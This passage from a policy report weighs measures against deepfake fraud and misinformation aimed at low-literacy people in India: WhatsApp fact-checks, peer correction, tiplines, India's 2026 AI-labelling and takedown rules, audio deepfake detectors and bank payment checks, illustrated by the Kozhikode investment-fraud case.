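The texts and the empathetic podcast did best, and the standard podcast had weaker effects. The empathetic podcast is therefore the version to try with people who read little. The trial is only indirect evidence about them, though, because its participants averaged 28 years old, 89% had secondary education, and all understood English. Audio also uses more data than text, and J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa* notes that mobile data there is expensive.

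It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The registry entry for *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary* (Bowles et al., 2022) includes a plan to measure it about nine months after the messages stopped, but gives no results.

*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020), an earlier study in Zimbabwe, found larger effects. It surveyed 864 people about Covid-19 messages from a source they trusted. The messages raised knowledge by 0.26 SD and cut the share of people breaking lockdown rules by 30 percentage points. The second result comes from a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list apply to them, so they need not admit to any one of them. A routine service should expect smaller effects, because the study covered information people urgently needed early in a pandemic, and people who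 receive such messages have usually signed up for them.

An Indian subscriber to a similar service could have heard about the Sitharaman videos in January and again in most months until August. The Kozhikode man had made his first payment seven months before January. The police account does not show whether his payments were equal and evenly spaced, but if they were, a warning that convinced him in January would have saved about 8 million of the 14 million rupees.

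### Correction by relatives and neighbours

In a private chat, only another member can contradict a false message. Sumitra Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard tested corrections from other group members in an online experiment in India, using screenshots of WhatsApp conversations. The corrections tended to lower belief in false claims, and a short one with no source did about as well as a more detailed one.

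This is encouraging for people who read little, since a correction like "that's not true, brother" can just as easily be sent as a voice note. But the researchers wrote the correction that participants saw. In a real group, somebody has to recognise the falsehood and be willing to say so, perhaps to an elder. Peer correction therefore depends on a few people having the skills that training is supposed to provide.

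Villages can make verification easier by having a known person to ask. Ahluwalia quotes a man who was told by phone that he had won 2.5 million rupees in a lottery. He paid a fee to verify his account. When the callers wanted a larger deposit, he asked the local "information entrepreneur", a person who helps villagers with digital services, and learned that it was a fraud. He lost the fee but kept the rest of his money. We can't tell from one story how often this works, but asking someone required no reading and no judgement about the voice on the phone. Lessons for adults might sensibly focus on whom to ask and when.

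During those 17 months, somebody could have asked the Kozhikode man where the money was going. But a trusted helper can act only if the victim talks, and people often keep an investment private and may be ashamed once they begin to doubt it.

### Tiplines for suspicious clips

A tipline does the checking for the user. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which fact-checkers launched in 2024, takes audio and video over WhatsApp and assesses whether AI made it. The sender needs to know how to forward a message and be able to understand the answer. A spoken reply in the sender's language would remove most of the need to read. At launch the unit worked in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, so many speakers of India's other languages would have needed help.

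Tiplines suit repeated frauds. By August, the PIB had been debunking the 22,000-rupee offer for months, so a tipline could have replied within seconds by matching the clip to an earlier one. Tiplines are less useful for new recordings, which experts take longer to check, and of little use against live phone calls, which leave the user nothing to forward.

The Kozhikode man would probably not have sent in the clip, because he believed it was genuine. A trainer could tell people to forward anything that asks for money, rather than whatever looks fake. That would produce many more messages to check, most of them repeats.

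Fact-checkers elsewhere would struggle to run such a service. In Mazhar's account of Pakistani newsrooms, only one journalist in ten reported having digital verification tools at work. A sub-editor at Geo Fact Check explains that audio is the hardest material to verify because it has no visual clues and there is often no original recording to compare it with.

### Labels and the 2026 Indian rules

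India has required labels on much AI-generated content since 20 February 2026. According to the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates, the rules cover realistic audio, pictures and video that people are likely to take for a real person or event, but not plain text or routine editing. Platforms must put a visible notice on synthetic pictures and video and a spoken notice at the start of synthetic audio. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata in each file to identify the system used to make it. This provenance mark is meant to show where a file came from even after people have passed it on.

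Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether a file is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label synthetic files.

For someone who cannot read, the spoken notice on audio is the most useful label. They cannot understand a written label on a video unless it also has a symbol or a voice. The government dropped a draft requirement that labels fill at least 10% of the content, so platforms can choose the size and format as long as the label is prominent.

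None of this helps much against fraudsters, who won't declare that their videos are AI-generated. The rules prohibit videos that deceptively misrepresent someone's identity or statements, and platforms must try to block and then remove them, not label them. Labels therefore mostly mark honest uses of AI. They could do harm if people conclude that an unlabelled video must be real. Nishith Desai Associates also warn that platforms afraid of penalties may label so much that users stop noticing the labels.

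The removal rules therefore matter most for the Sitharaman videos. Platforms must now take down unlawful content within three hours, instead of 36, and sexual material within two hours of a complaint from the person shown. A platform that knowingly lets prohibited content stay up can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what users post. Officials send removal notices through a central portal, SAHYOG (*India Tightens Deepfake Rules*, 2026). In May, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) published a notification about issuing notices to platforms. The PIB is part of this ministry, so the ministry that identifies a fake can also press for its removal.

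The three hours begin when the platform receives a notice, and many people may have seen the video by then. Nine of the 11 PIB notices came after the rules took effect, and the offer debunked in April reappeared in August. This is good evidence that the rules have not ended the fraud, but not of whether they reduced it. There appears to be no published audit of how many videos platforms blocked or how quickly they removed the rest. A regulator could test this by posting harmless videos of a consenting official and timing the response.

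Nishith Desai Associates think the rules could also cover private messaging, because the wording includes services that merely transmit synthetic content. When the draft came out, officials said WhatsApp would have to limit the spread of AI content once someone alerted the company to it, according to a news agency report that TaxTMI reposted. That would still depend on a member of the group reporting the message.

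### Automatic detectors

If a platform or phone runs a detector in the background, the user doesn't have to do anything. The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is the equal error rate, which is the percentage of fakes it misses when engineers have adjusted it to wrongly flag the same percentage of genuine recordings. A rate of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than chance.

Published error rates for detecting fake Urdu speech differ enormously. Munir and colleagues tested a detector named AASIST-L on fakes from two speech generators and found equal error rates of 49.5% and 52.4%, about the same as guessing. Owais, Jadoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake audio detection in low-resource languages*, reached 0.50% with a version of Whisper, a speech model. They trained their detectors on an existing Urdu collection that they had extended with extra recordings. The contrast suggests that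 a lack of suitable training data is a bigger obstacle than the language itself.

A rate of 0.5% on a prepared collection does not guarantee the same rate on a village phone. Fraudsters may use a generator that the detector was not trained on, and phone calls are noisy. Owais and colleagues found that smaller, simpler models performed less well when the researchers added noise or changed the pitch and tempo. Those models would fit most easily on a cheap phone, and detection in an encrypted chat would have to run on the phone itself.

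The task is even harder when fakes are rare. If one voice note in 1,000 is a clone, a detector with an error rate of 0.5% will catch it almost every time but will also flag about five genuine ones. At 5%, it will flag about 50. A family that gets 50 false alarms for each real clone will soon ignore the warnings, so running a detector on every voice note would be a mistake. It would be more useful to run it only on recordings that ask for money, or on adverts before a platform publishes them, when a person can check the flagged ones.

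The Indian government is paying for 13 projects on responsible AI, including the detectors Saakshya and AI Vishleshak and a tool for detecting cloned voices in real time. It has not said how well these tools work in languages such as Bhojpuri or Magahi, which many of the Bihar pupils spoke at home. Buyers should ask for error rates by language, measured on compressed recordings made with current software.

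### Delays and questions before a payment

A payment check can work without anyone judging whether the video is real. Manorama News (2026) reports that an elderly couple near Kozhikode lost 300,000 rupees to a fraud that used an AI video of Sitharaman. Bank officials then prevented a further loss. This is the only case here in which an institution is known to have interrupted the fraud.

Delaying a payment and asking about it help with different scams. A 24-hour hold would help a mother who has just heard her son's cloned voice begging for money, because it would give her time to reach him. It would have done little for the Kozhikode man, who believed the scam for 17 months. He needed someone to ask what the payments were for, and that person needed to know that victims often cite a minister's video. His payments averaged 470,000 rupees and went out about every two and a half weeks, so the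 bank had plenty of chances to notice.

Questioning customers about their transfers costs money. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers, 100 of them to fraudsters, and its software selects 10,000 for a phone call, including 50 of the fraudulent ones. Staff would make 200 calls for each fraud they caught. At a dollar a call, that is $200, far less than the Kozhikode man's average payment of about $5,000. But one of the rural women in Ahluwalia's report lost 7,000 rupees, about $75, and called it "a huge blow". No bank would spend $200 to save $75. If the decision is left to banks, they will protect customers with savings and leave small losses to the people who can least afford them.

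Automatic measures can fill part of this gap. When somebody pays a new recipient, a payment app could ask aloud, in the user's language, "Did this person promise you money if you pay first?" That costs almost nothing per payment. The question could lose its effect with repetition, as written prompts seem to, so it should play only for first payments or unusual sums.

Banks will try harder if they bear some of the loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, and they may hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. A rule like that would shift scrutiny from the victim's judgment to the bank's checks on the payment.

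### Where each measure could have stopped the loss

The table applies the measures to the Kozhikode case. Training is in it for comparison.

| Measure | What a person who reads little must do | When it could have acted | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform blocks the advert | Nothing | Before he saw the video | Stricter rules began eight months after the first payment |
| Label on the video | Understand a symbol or spoken notice | When he saw the video | Fraudsters do not declare their fakes |
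| Automatic detector | Nothing, if the platform runs it | Before or when he saw the video | New software, re-edited clips |
| Training | Recall that no honest investment pays 25 times the deposit in a week | When he saw the video | No evidence yet for older adults |
| Tipline | Forward the clip and listen to the reply | Before the first payment | He did not suspect it |
| Relative or local helper | Mention the investment to somebody | Before any of the 30 payments | He may have kept it private |
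| Fact-checks by chat | Listen to a short message | From January 2026, after about seven months of payments | He may have ignored it |
| Bank asks about the payment | Answer a phone call | Before any of the 30 payments | He may have insisted on paying |

Blocking the advert comes first and protects everybody who would have seen it. The bank and the helper had the most chances to step in, because each new payment gave them another. Training and tiplines mattered most on the first day. None of these measures is reliable enough to justify dropping the others, but they fail for different reasons, so a family with several of them is much safer than one with only one.

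### Who should guard against which threat

An official can divide the work by asking two questions. The first is whether the harm has to pass through a company or public office that can see it. If it does, that body should carry most of the responsibility. The second is whether an ordinary person could reject the message without recognizing it as fake. If so, training is worth paying for. When both answers are yes, the institution and the user share responsibility. When both are no, somebody has to create a way for an institution to act, such as a village helper or a police phone line staffed at night.

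| Threat | Assign mainly to | What institutions should do | What training should teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake adverts for investments | Institutions | Platforms check adverts that show ministers; banks question large payments to new recipients | Refuse any offer that multiplies money within weeks |
| Fake welfare schemes | Both | Officials announce real schemes by radio and in village meetings | Never pay to receive a benefit; ask the local helper |
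| Cloned voice of a relative asking for money | Both | Banks and payment apps delay first payments to new recipients | Ring the relative's saved number |
| False cures in voice notes or videos | Training | Health workers answer questions | Judge the claim, whoever seems to make it |
| Rumours of kidnappers or attacks | Both | Police answer the rumour within hours and protect anyone it accuses | Ask who saw it; do not forward it |
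| Sexual deepfakes | Institutions | Platforms remove them within two hours; police investigate | Such fakes exist, so do not blame the person shown |
| Political clips before a vote | Both | Broadcasters and fact-checkers publish their findings quickly | Wait for a second source |
| Genuine recordings that the speaker calls fake | Institutions | Independent experts examine the original file | Keep the original; look for witnesses |

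The entry on kidnapping rumours is the hardest to decide. Only the people in the chat can stop the message from spreading. But if one listener in a hundred believes it and joins a mob, the training has failed to prevent violence, and only the police can protect the stranger the mob targets. A district that runs lessons on rumours should also agree with the police on who will respond to them, in which languages and how fast.

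The choice also depends on what the funder can influence. An education ministry can add the rules about money and calling back to a school course, but it has no power over Facebook. A central bank can change the payment rules for every customer without training anyone. A small charity can do neither. Its money may go furthest in training one trusted helper in each village and making sure that everyone, including the women who share a phone, knows where to find that person before they pay.
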